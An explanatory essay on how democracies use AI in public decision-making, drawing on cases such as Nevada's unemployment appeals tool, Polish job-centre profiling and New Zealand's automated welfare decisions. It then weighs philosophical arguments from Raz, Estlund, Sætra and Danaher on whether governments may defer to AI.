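# Whether democracies can use AI in decision-making without becoming dependent on it

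## What it means for a democracy to depend on AI

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort evidence, estimate who will reoffend or commit fraud, draft rules and letters, and recommend decisions. In many cases an official still approves the result. People disagree about how much that approval is worth after a few years, because officials, courts and voters may no longer be able to tell when the software is wrong or manage without it.

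Nevada's unemployment appeals are an ordinary example. A person who disagrees with a decision on benefits can appeal, and a state employee acting as a referee then holds a hearing, takes evidence and writes a ruling within 30 days. In March 2026 the state was about to change how rulings are written. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a tool run by Google that processes the hearing record and the documents, checks the relevant law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must then sign. According to *Wrong answers, faster*, a hostile opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the tool has since gone into use and claimants cannot opt out of it.

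The state had good reasons to want help. When the pandemic shut Nevada's hotels and entertainment venues in 2020, weekly benefit claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, as Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) recounts, and people waited a long time for money they needed. The employment department set out its hopes in an award entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025): drafts in minutes where decisions had taken days or weeks, a more even application of the law from case to case, and referees with more time to judge whether a witness is credible. The entry also reports a cut of up to 75% in response times, but the department wrote it before the tool went into use, so the figure is better read as another hope. Governments elsewhere want much the same things, along with lower costs and fewer human slips. A tired official misreads a date,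 or two offices apply one rule in two ways, and software could spare people both. (It could also repeat a single mistake in every case it handles.)

Nevada's AI tool takes about five minutes to draft a ruling on an unemployment appeal, and the referee's review takes another 10 to 30. Without AI, a ruling takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. An appeal therefore now takes roughly 15 to 35 minutes, which is slower than before for the simplest cases. Nearly all of the time saved comes from complicated cases, where half an hour of checking has to replace hours of working through the file. Okemwa, in *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, who expects the savings only if the review is "very cursory". Skip Daly, a state senator, worries about habit: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

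### Reliance, deference and automation bias

Shah and Daly are describing different things, and researchers have separate words for them. *Reliance* means using an AI system's output in reaching a decision, whether or not this is wise. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is observable behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. Either can exist without the other. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the motives for relying on a system, and neither requires trusting it.

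Polish job centres depended on a scoring system that many of them considered useless. From 2014 to 2019, the system sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule it, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was a lack of time to think a case through, but clerks also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Yet 44% of local job centres told the government that the profiling was useless in their daily work.

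*Deference* is narrower than reliance. It means adopting a recommendation because the system made it, without weighing the case oneself. This can be sensible, as with a pocket calculator. *Automation bias* is the mistake of following automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, or without looking for such evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the standard division into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Nevada's trials on old appeals showed how each could happen. Sometimes the tool referred to the wrong Nevada law, and a referee who signed such a draft would commit an error of commission. The tool also sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. A referee who never opened the file would then commit an error of omission, which is harder to avoid because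 nothing in the draft looks wrong. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, says that his staff have fixed both faults.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. They can do some of both through *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits their existing beliefs or stereotypes.

Counting *overrides*, the human decisions that depart from a system's recommendation, is not enough to establish whether people defer to the system. Spanish police may overrule the software that estimates how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner, but they accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). That sounds like deference but may not be. Nevada's contract with Google required that state workers judge nine out of ten of the tool's decisions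 correct. Suppose the tool just meets that standard on 1,000 appeals, each of which the state either allows or refuses. A perfect referee signs 900 drafts and overrides the 100 bad ones. A referee who signs everything issues 100 wrong rulings. A third referee, who overrides 100 drafts at random to look diligent, has the same override rate as the perfect one but corrects only about 10 errors, spoils about 90 sound drafts and issues about 180 wrong rulings.

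It matters whether people override the system when it is wrong or when it is right. Raees and Papangelis adopt a similar definition of *appropriate reliance* as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Under this strict standard, someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may decide very well, but Raees and Papangelis would still call this mere compliance. The standard seems pedantic for a single appeal but right for an institution, because a system that was accurate last year may not stay accurate once the legislature amends the law or the supplier changes the model.

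### Three forms of dependence

A public body is *dependent* on AI, rather than just reliant on it, if it has lost any one of three abilities: to notice serious AI errors, to decide adequately without AI, or to stop using AI without more expense or disruption than it can bear. The amount of AI it uses does not determine whether it is dependent. Nevada could rely on the tool for every appeal without becoming dependent on it if referees decided one in twenty before seeing the draft, the department compared the results, and it kept enough trained people to go back to the old procedure. A school authority that runs an allocation program only once a year is dependent if nobody on its staff can check the result or produce one by other means.

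Dependence of judgement begins when officials stop weighing cases themselves. Poland's job centres came close to this in many areas, where officials in practice left the final decision to the computer. The centres showed little sign of the other two forms of dependence. The ministry had written the scoring rules itself, so the state did not depend on a company, and offices that found the profiling useless could hardly have needed it to do their work. The government ended the system by amending a law.

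The next form is dependence of capacity, in which the body can no longer do the work itself. Suppose a tax office replaces most of its 400 examiners with software that it owns outright, keeping only 20. These 20 weigh every case that the software refers to them, recheck a random sample of the rest and catch its mistakes, so their judgement remains sound. But if the software fails, 20 people must do the work of 400. Hiring is only part of the remedy, and switching the software off does not restore what the office may have lost. *AI Debris* (2026), which discusses what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that an organisation may be short of skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in human decisions.

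*Supplier dependence* means being unable to replace one company's AI system without serious loss or delay, even if other AI could do the work. It can occur even when staff keep their skill and judgement. In another invented case, the officers of a licensing authority think hard about every application and could decide new ones on paper tomorrow, but ten years of records are stored in one company's format and moving them would take eighteen months.

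Nevada negotiated terms that give the state control of the encryption keys and require the data to stay in the continental United States. These terms guard against intruders but do not make it easier to change supplier. Dina Neal, another state senator, objects that certain companies "have control over almost all of our data".

### Four tests, and what democracy adds

Four questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular public body.

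1. Can it notice a serious error? Somebody needs the time, the information and the skill to find one, and a reason to look.
2. Can it decide adequately without the system? "Adequately" allows for slower work. The answer turns on *fallback capacity*: the staff, skills, records and procedures with which a body can do the work if the AI is withdrawn.
3. Can it replace the system, with a rival product or one of its own, without serious loss or delay?
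4. Can it reverse what the system decided? That means finding the people affected, reopening their cases and making good the loss.

A body can pass the first three tests and fail the last if it spots the error and switches to a better system but leaves thousands of wrong decisions in place. Nevada probably passes the second test for now, since its referees wrote every ruling themselves until this year, but whether it passes the first is less certain. The tests also depend on one another. The contract's accuracy figure counts a draft as correct when state workers judge it correct, so the state can measure the tool only as long as it employs people who know how to decide an appeal.

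A private firm might accept some dependence on an AI system that costs less than the staff it replaced and makes fewer mistakes, and the firm's customers can go elsewhere. An unemployed person in Nevada has no other department to turn to. Public decisions bind people who did not choose the decision-maker, so in a democracy the decision-maker has to answer to voters, the legislature, the courts and the people affected. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions. The practical side of that duty is *contestability*, an affected person's ability to learn the grounds of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. The law usually protects contestability by requiring *human oversight*, which means that a person can understand,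 check and reverse what an AI system recommends or does.

In the Polish case, the main objection before the Constitutional Court was that the government had decided which facts the scoring tool would use, when parliament should have done so in a statute. The court agreed in 2018. A more accurate score would have had the same defect. The case also suggests that an office can fail the first test while the country passes it. Clerks rarely overrode the system, but others noticed the trouble. A digital rights group went to court to obtain the scoring rules, state auditors found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and the human rights commissioner brought the constitutional case.

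One may object that democracies have always handed decisions to people whom most citizens cannot check. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that delegating to elected representatives is compatible with self-government because journalism, opposition, courts and associations preserve the ability to understand, criticise and replace them. Not every citizen has to be an expert, but some people must be able to build AI systems, others to interpret them, and those affected to challenge them. On this view, the objection is correct about past delegation but leaves open whether these abilities will survive when decisions are handed to AI.

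They might even grow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that earlier technologies made government more capable but less transparent, and that AI could break this pattern by explaining technical material in plain language and revealing hidden assumptions to courts, Congress and the public. That would be a real gain on the first test, if AI is deployed well. But a legislature that needs AI to follow an agency's use of AI has to face the four questions itself.

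### Scores, language models and agents as advisers

How hard the tests are to pass depends partly on the kind of adviser. A *risk score* is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person, that predicts an outcome such as reoffending or fraud. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which gives each recorded fact a weight, adds up the weights that apply, and converts the sum into a probability. Auditors can inspect the weights to see which facts raise a score. Other scores come from methods such as deep neural networks, whose workings even experts cannot usefully inspect, so auditors have to feed in cases and study the resulting scores. Either way, the official receives only a score and must supply the reasons, including whatever the records leave out.

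A *language model* is an AI system trained on text that answers questions, drafts documents and gives reasons in ordinary language. Nevada's tool is used this way, and its written arguments have one advantage over a number: a referee can look up each law they cite. But Rystrøm and colleagues caution that the stated reasons may not reflect what produced the answer, and that fluent, persuasive prose may strengthen automation bias. An outside company has usually trained the model, and a public body may assume that a generally capable model will handle local rules well. New York City's chatbot for business owners wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

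An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little instruction between them. An agent handling a benefit appeal might request payroll records, choose which statements matter, calculate the sum due, write the ruling and stop the payments. An official who saw only the ruling would be approving dozens of earlier choices without knowing the agent had made them. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that people must oversee an agent while it runs and be able to step in, because a check at the end comes after the agent has acted.

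## What governments already hand to AI

Governments hand over the least judgement when they use AI to sort information, more when it drafts text or recommends a decision, and the most when it decides by itself. Even sorting requires some judgement, because grouping thousands of letters into a dozen themes determines much of what a minister will hear about.

### Sorting

When the British government consults the public on a policy, officials normally read a batch of responses, agree on a list of themes, then read every response and tag it with the themes it contains. Consult, a tool the government built in-house, proposes the themes for officials to edit and approve, then uses a language model to tag the responses. In 2025 a commission on the water industry in England and Wales received over 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, according to the UK government's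 *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

If that means 22 hours of staff time, it comes to less than two seconds per response, so the experts must have checked a sample. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* describes a comparison with human reviewers on a sample, and the team read stakeholders' submissions in full. The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. A fairer comparison uses the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with every theme missed or wrongly added. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and they scored 0.74 against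 each other.

The Incubator for AI, which built the tool, published a fuller test on another consultation, about disability benefits, in *Consult Evaluation* (2025). In it, 125 people checked the tags on 87,738 responses, taking a median of 19 seconds per check. They left the tags unchanged 73% of the time, whereas two people checking the same response ended up with identical tags only 65% of the time. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But the reviewers could see Consult's tags before choosing their own, which makes the comparison much weaker. When two people correct the same set of tags, each person's version will usually be closer to the original than to the other person's, whether or not the original was good. The Department for Transport used a better design for a similar tool, testing it both with reviewers who could see the AI's answer and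 with reviewers who could not.

Reviewers mostly corrected omissions, adding 19,047 tags and removing 6,498. These corrections moved the common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average, so Consult seems good enough for finding out what most people are worried about. It may be worse at finding the one respondent who has spotted a legal flaw. The ranking test didn't check this, because it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses.

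The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag those that may be meant only to waste time (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). The lower house has backed a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies classifies legislative material with a program named Ulysses, and is adding a chat tool and easier access to commercial language models.

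### Drafting and recommending

Officials who draft with AI may not have to think about some of the wording. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which writes the country's bills, has tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. The office linked the trial to concerns about over-reliance and about who controls the data. The notes matter because a busy member of parliament may read them and skip the clauses themselves. The US Department of Transportation plans to go further by using Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that judges could strike down such rules if agencies don't follow procedure properly.

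In Estonia, AI has been used to check legislation without taking over anyone's judgement. A member of the public built an AI checker that found a mistake in draft legislation on gambling tax that was costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI. This kind of tool adds a check on human work, and if it breaks down, the drafters can carry on as before.

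British officials used to have their own drafting assistant, Redbox, which at its peak helped 5,330 of them summarise documents and write briefings. The government has stopped developing it because technology companies now offer similar tools, often within software deals that departments already have. This probably saves money, and Redbox's code remains public, but departments now rent products for an everyday task instead of using a tool that the state could maintain itself.

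A recommendation goes further than a draft because it answers the question the official has to decide. The risk scores used by Allegheny County and the Spanish police count as recommendations, as do the drafts from Nevada's tool, which include a proposed outcome. *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, an opinion piece in Savage Minds, also cites Chinese courts, where judges receive similar past rulings and a recommended result with the case file, and the Pentagon's Maven system, which suggests options for military strikes. In each case, an official can still reject the recommendation, at least formally.

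### Deciding: New Zealand's welfare law

In May 2026 New Zealand's Parliament gave the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, a broad power to let software make decisions. The previous law allowed this only for a short list of matters. Clause 36 of the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, repeals the list and lets the ministry approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the provisions it covers. The bill's explanatory note describes an automated decision as one with no substantial human involvement.

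The same clause requires the ministry to have a standard for automation that addresses seven topics, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight. The ministry approves this standard itself, after consulting the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. The clause leaves the content open, so the standard could address human oversight by requiring a person to check every suspended payment or by requiring an audit once a year.

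So far the software does simple things. The Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) covers two benefits for people who are raising someone else's child. From 1 July the system continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer does not reply in time. In Work and Income's *Modernising our processes*, the ministry tells claimants that it automates only decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion, and that it does not use generative AI. New Zealand is therefore an important example of delegated power, though a poor one of advanced AI in government. The ministry's own policy limits automation to simple rules, and clause 36 does not require that limit.

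The government argues that the Ministry of Social Development makes millions of decisions a year, many of them routine, and that automation would free staff to help people find work. The ministry expects net savings of NZ$158 million over five years from this law and a related one of 2025, according to its disclosure statement for Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). It promises to tell people when software has made a decision about them and to have a person review any decision they challenge. It has also withdrawn automation from some food and dental grants to strengthen human involvement, as Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* reports, so it can evidently still stop using automation in some cases. The Privacy Commissioner welcomed the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the breadth of the power.

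In *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt*, the main public service union, the Public Service Association, complains that the government rushed the bill through under urgency, a procedure that shortens debate. Its national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, calls it a gamble to cut 8,700 public jobs and hope that AI fills the gap. The association welcomes AI that makes staff more productive, but argues that somebody must be left to catch the errors. That argument does not depend on the union's interest in protecting its members' jobs.

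Events later that year are relevant to the argument, though less directly than the union suggests. The 2025 law required many claimants to confirm their circumstances every year. The Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* describes a ministry review that found the ministry had wrongly suspended more than 30,000 payments. The main reasons the review gave were that officials had forgotten to exempt a winter heating payment for pensioners when they drafted the law, and that staff could not keep up with the forms people returned, many by post. Neither is a software fault, so the episode does not show that automated decisions are inaccurate.

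The case shows how an office can fail to notice a serious error that its own staff have seen. An employee raised the heating problem on 30 April. Others kept raising it and were told, correctly, that the system was working as the law intended. Senior managers did not learn of it until 13 August. Meanwhile, automatic emails warning people that their payments would stop led more of them to contact the ministry, which added to the backlog. The ministry repaid everyone, but when the second problem became public, it could not say how many people were affected because the information was in individual files, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*.

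### Automating while staff leave

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software, buildings and supplies for the federal government, aims to save or automate a million hours of work. Its deputy head, Michael Lynch, said in April 2026 that the agency had identified 400,000 of them. In Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026), he says the aim is to move people to more valuable work and "not replace people". The agency's count soon reached 900,000, but according to FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use*, 500,000 of those hours came from employees' reports that a process could be improved or dropped with AI, so some of those savings may not have happened yet.

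At least 2,100 GSA employees had already accepted an offer to resign by July 2025, as Government Executive (2025) reported, and the agency had closed 18F, its technology consultancy for other agencies, and laid off many others who modernised and oversaw government technology. Savage Minds puts the total reduction in staff at nearly 40% since October 2024.

A full-time job is roughly 2,000 hours a year, so a million hours is the work of about 500 people, and 2,100 people resigned. Even if the agency reaches its target and saves the same million hours every year, AI will cover less than a quarter of the lost work. Unless the remaining work was never needed, colleagues or contractors must do it or it will go undone. Lynch says the smaller agency has not slowed down.

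An office that adds AI and keeps its full staff retains fallback capacity that it would lose by automating as people leave, even with identical software. In an imaginary office, 100 caseworkers settle 1,000 claims a day, and AI takes over 30% of the work. If everyone stays, the office has 30 people's time to spend on checking the software and on difficult claims, and it can return to its old pace the next morning if the software fails. If 30 people leave, the office still settles 1,000 claims a day and looks more efficient, but nobody has time to check the software. When it fails, 300 claims a day pile up until the office can hire and train replacements.

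It also matters whether an agency automates work before or after it cuts jobs. Automating first lets it find out what the software does badly before deciding which jobs to cut. If it cuts first, it needs the software to work, so managers have a reason not to look too hard for mistakes. Resignation offers make this worse, because the people who accept them may not be the ones whose work a machine can do. Taxpayers may fairly expect some of the savings, so a government need not keep every post. But it should cut fewer staff hours than it automates, and use the difference to check the software and keep people who can do the work.

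### A plan without voters and a minister without clear powers

The United Arab Emirates intends to go much further than any of these countries. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes agents that carry out tasks and make decisions autonomously. The framework also includes training for all federal employees and a phased introduction with continuous assessment. Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reports that officials were still working on the technology and data infrastructure in August, so for now this is a plan.

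Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, former officials of UNESCO and the Slovenian government, call the plan reckless. They imagine an agent freezing a mother's benefits and her appeal going from one automated system to another. Their evidence comes from older, simpler welfare systems elsewhere, so it is better evidence of the danger of weak oversight than of what agents will do. A more specific worry is that the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology, so a minister who stops an agent to investigate an error risks a worse assessment.

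Voters cannot remove the UAE's government, so it can ignore mistakes more easily than a democracy can. In New Zealand, an opposition member asked Prime Minister Christopher Luxon whether automation and the new reviews had led to wrongly cancelled benefits, and Luxon told Parliament he was confident they had not. Within days, reporters showed that people had wrongly lost payments, and the ministry confirmed it. Elections and a free press made the error much harder to ignore, though they did not prevent it.

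Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has given an AI system named Diella the title of minister, with responsibility for tackling corruption. It addressed parliament in 2025, and it runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist quoted in Savage Minds, describes it as "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system" and complains that nobody knows what data it uses or who maintains it. A better measure of Diella's power than its title is whether its output alone can affect a citizen or a company before a person approves it. By that measure, the New Zealand software that can stop a carer's payment has more demonstrated power than Diella.

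### What inventories and announcements leave out

Some governments publish lists of their systems. These help outsiders find out that a system exists, but they go out of date. The UK's register entry for DSIT's *Consult* describes a tool in early development with a limited number of test users, although the government has since used it on live consultations. New Zealand's notices are more precise because they give the benefit, the steps automated and the starting date.

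Even a perfect list would not show how often officials follow the AI's output, or why. The Consult evaluation comes closest with its figure of 73%, but a reviewer who agreed with the tags and one who clicked past them would leave the same record. Telling them apart would require blind checks, or planting wrong answers to see who catches them. Hours saved also don't show whether an office could manage without AI, because the figure is the same whether the people who used to do the work are still employed there or have left. An office could learn more by switching the system off for a week and counting the unfinished cases at the end.

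## Arguments over whether a democracy may defer to a better judge

Errors and lost skills are practical reasons to be careful with AI, and they would weaken if the software became good enough. Some philosophers think a democracy would then have little reason to refuse the software's decisions, while others think accuracy is not the only thing that matters.

A hypothetical country of 10 million households must choose between Budget A, which raises family benefits, and Budget B, which cuts income tax. One AI system forecasts that A would leave 100,000 fewer children in poverty than B, while B would leave the average household €300 a year better off than A. Parliament then votes. A different AI system makes the same forecast but also chooses the budget, and the finance ministry carries it out.

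Households would gain €3 billion a year in total from B, or €30,000 for each child A would keep out of poverty. People should prefer A if they think keeping a child out of poverty is worth more than €30,000 a year, and B if they think it is worth less. Members of parliament make this judgement when they choose between the budgets, even if they never mention a figure.

### The case for following the better judge

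The argument for deference has three premises: officials should decide well, because people have to live with the results; AI judges better than officials on some matters; and people should follow those who judge better than they do. The conclusion is that officials should follow the AI on those matters.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify submitting one's will to somebody else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that a legitimate authority helps the people who obey it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the main test is whether people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by working things out for themselves. For example, taxpayers already have reason to pay a fair share towards common needs, but few could work out what share is fair. A tax office that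 can do so provides a service, and its demand replaces the taxpayer's own calculation unless it is clearly wrong. Taxpayers who recalculated their share every year and paid only if they agreed with the demand would lose most of the benefit of having a tax office.

This test doesn't require the authority to be human. But it supports only limited deference because it applies to each subject separately. Software that is better than officials at detecting tax fraud gains no authority over pensions. Raz also makes an exception for choices where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. For example, a man should choose his own friends even if government psychologists might choose better ones. A national budget may be a choice of this kind, since it settles what citizens owe one another.

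People must also be able to know that an authority passes the test before they are justified in following it. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises Raz's account over this condition, which is hard to meet for the AI that picks budgets. The forecasting AI can build a record, because the country eventually sees what happened under the budget it adopted. But nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected budget, so a long run of accurate forecasts is only weak evidence that an AI *chooses* well.

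The two systems also require different kinds of deference. Philosophers distinguish an authority on what to believe, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, from an authority on what to do. Parliament can accept the forecasting AI's predictions as a patient accepts a diagnosis and still vote as it likes, but following the other AI means giving up its own vote.

### Which political decisions are well defined

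The best AI models of 2026 match or beat experts on many well-defined tasks, so it is safe to grant that AI sometimes judges better than officials. A task is well defined if people agree on what counts as success and can check whether it was achieved. Some government work qualifies, such as finding the drafting mistake that was costing Estonia gambling tax. Nobody wanted the mistake, and anyone who read the clause carefully could confirm it. Forecasts of tax revenue also qualify, although they can only be checked later.

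Other decisions look well defined only because somebody has already settled a disagreement. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) suggests that AI could adjust traffic lights and speed limits to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties. But a city can nearly always save a few more lives by slowing everyone down, so somebody has to decide how many minutes of driving a life is worth. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out that no established science determines which goal a society should optimise.

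The choice between budgets A and B is not well defined until somebody decides how much keeping a child out of poverty is worth. The forecast is much better defined, but it still involves some judgement, such as where to draw the poverty line. It can also decide the vote. Suppose that most members of parliament would pay up to €40,000 a year to keep a child out of poverty. If the forecast is that A would do this for 100,000 children, it costs households €30,000 per child, and those members should choose A. If the true figure is 60,000, it costs €50,000 per child, and they should choose B. A parliament that can vote on the budget but cannot question the forecast therefore has less power than it appears to.

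### Sætra's division of labour

In Sætra's scheme, politics, not AI, first establishes a society's fundamental values, and the government should then carry out whichever policies serve them best. If AI is better than people at finding such policies, he argues, it should have the power to choose and implement them. He tests the idea on a "magical decision box" that takes in goals and constraints and returns policies. The box has beaten human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody can work out how.

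Sætra would use the box if God had made it, but profit-seeking companies make real AI, so he adds conditions. People must keep democratic control of society's basic goals, a human council must supervise the AI, and the government must have a backup in case the AI fails or people want to use less of it. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many systems trained on normal behaviour. He also says his argument holds only if AI becomes better at making policy. With these conditions, Sætra defends heavy reliance on AI but not dependence on it.

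Sætra's case is strongest where AI finds a policy that is better by everybody's standards. Suppose it proposes a Budget C that would leave 110,000 fewer children in poverty than B and the average household €310 better off than under A. C beats both on both counts, so members can agree on it without agreeing on how to weigh poverty against income. His example is the AI Economist, a system that designed taxes that both raised productivity and reduced inequality, though only in a simulated economy. A parliament offered such a budget would need a good reason to turn it down, such as harm to pensioners that neither figure measures.

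Usually no option is best on every count, which makes the division of labour hard to maintain. Parliament would have to tell the AI in advance how much it values lifting a child out of poverty, and few members would know until they saw what the money could buy. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues that people form their preferences in the process of governing, and that officials who carry out a policy also reshape it. Parliament could sensibly look at the AI's proposals, revise its values and ask again, but it would then be making the choice itself, with the AI supplying forecasts.

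Sætra also expects more people to take part in politics once it is about values rather than technical detail. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. This is evidence that the public can help set an algorithm's goals, but on a far smaller scale than a national budget, where the losers have to pay whether or not they took part. Sætra is more cautious in *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*. He says AI should help citizens deliberate rather than do it for them, because people come to understand one another by talking through their differences.

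### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not give someone the right to rule them. Some democrats oppose rule by experts by denying that political questions have true answers, and others by denying that a small elite knows them. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) explains that he finds neither reply conclusive. He grants that some people know better than others what the government should do, but asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know exactly what her brother-in-law should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his meals. The same objection would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake.

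Stephen Darwall makes a similar objection to Raz with the case of a financial adviser. A client would do better by following the adviser's instructions, so the adviser seems to pass Raz's test, yet she has no standing to demand obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two possible replies for Raz. The client may not be obliged to pursue money at all, or this may be a choice people should make for themselves. A parliament could give either reason just as well for not deferring to an AI that recommends the budget that would make the country richer.

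Estlund developed his view in a 2006 debate on Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more power. Estlund replied that reasonable citizens could doubt whether economists' knowledge entitles them to rule, and that this is enough to defeat their claim to rule, even if the economists are right. Caplan objected that majorities boss people about too. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts this and says that the question of what entitles someone to rule can sometimes have a satisfactory answer.

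The usual argument for obeying a majority is based on equality. People who must share one set of laws disagree about what those laws should be, and a vote gives each of them an equal say. Anyone who ignores the result puts their own judgement above everybody else's. This argument does not depend on whether the majority judges well, and on that basis *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

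Suppose Budget B passes and a family misses out on the higher benefits in Budget A. If the AI chose B, a minister can tell them only that the AI is usually right, whereas if parliament chose B, the minister can say that their votes counted as much as anyone's and that they can campaign to reverse the decision.

But parliament could pass a law that binds it to the AI's choice. The minister would then have a better reply, because elected representatives would have put the AI in charge. Estlund's objection rules out an AI that governs merely because it knows best, but it is much weaker against one that a parliament appoints and can dismiss.

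### Danaher's threat of algocracy

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* argues that a legitimate procedure must allow citizens to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. He also thinks legitimacy depends on both a procedure's results and how it treats people. A respectful procedure that kept producing terrible decisions would not be legitimate, and neither would an accurate one that relied on cruelty to witnesses.

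Danaher separates opacity from secrecy, because an agency could publish everything about a system and still leave people unable to follow it. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products sit side by side. The arrangement is efficient and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks citizens are owed more understanding than these workers have. They need not follow every calculation, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a system's decisions, not just know that it "finds likely tax evaders".

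Danaher thinks requiring a person to review each decision may not help. A reviewer cannot assess a system that is too opaque, and if specialists can interpret it, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back rule by experts. Even so, he does not want to dismantle these systems. An understaffed tax agency can catch more evasion with them, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. He weighs the loss of understanding against these gains, and is pessimistic about avoiding it.

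Danaher wrote about data-mining systems that could not explain their results. A language model can at least produce an explanation in plain words, but even a true explanation would meet only half of his requirement. As Sorota writes in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". To take part, people also need some means of changing the result.

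*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes Danaher's emphasis on opacity. It argues that opaque government loses legitimacy only when the opacity leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. If so, standards made for human rulers would apply less strongly to algorithms. This may be right about an algorithm considered alone, but the finance ministry that carries out Budget B still owes people reasons for it, whether or not the software does. The argument therefore does little to excuse governments that rely on opaque software.

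In the budget case, opponents of B who see the forecast can say that the figures are wrong, or that they accept the figures and would pay more than €30,000 to keep a child out of poverty. If an AI returns only the answer "B", they cannot tell which argument to make, and most of the damage comes from this. Publishing the value the AI assigns to keeping a child out of poverty would remove much of the difficulty, even if the rest of the system remained opaque.

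### The comparison with earlier delegation

Sætra replies to Danaher that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and judge them by results. Danaher answers that an existing defect is no reason to accept a more serious one. Sætra says the system he describes might be better than the present one, though not ideal. The present system does involve a lot of deference, which supports his argument. Sorota observes that agencies write rules and central banks set interest rates with little direct public involvement. But Sorota considers this dangerous, because people used to leaving decisions to specialists may hardly notice when software takes over.

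The precedent supports Sætra's argument only if people can understand, criticise and replace an AI as they can their representatives. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* applies these conditions even to an imaginary AI that carries out every task flawlessly once somebody has set the goal. People would still have to decide whose purposes the AI should serve and who must answer for the result.

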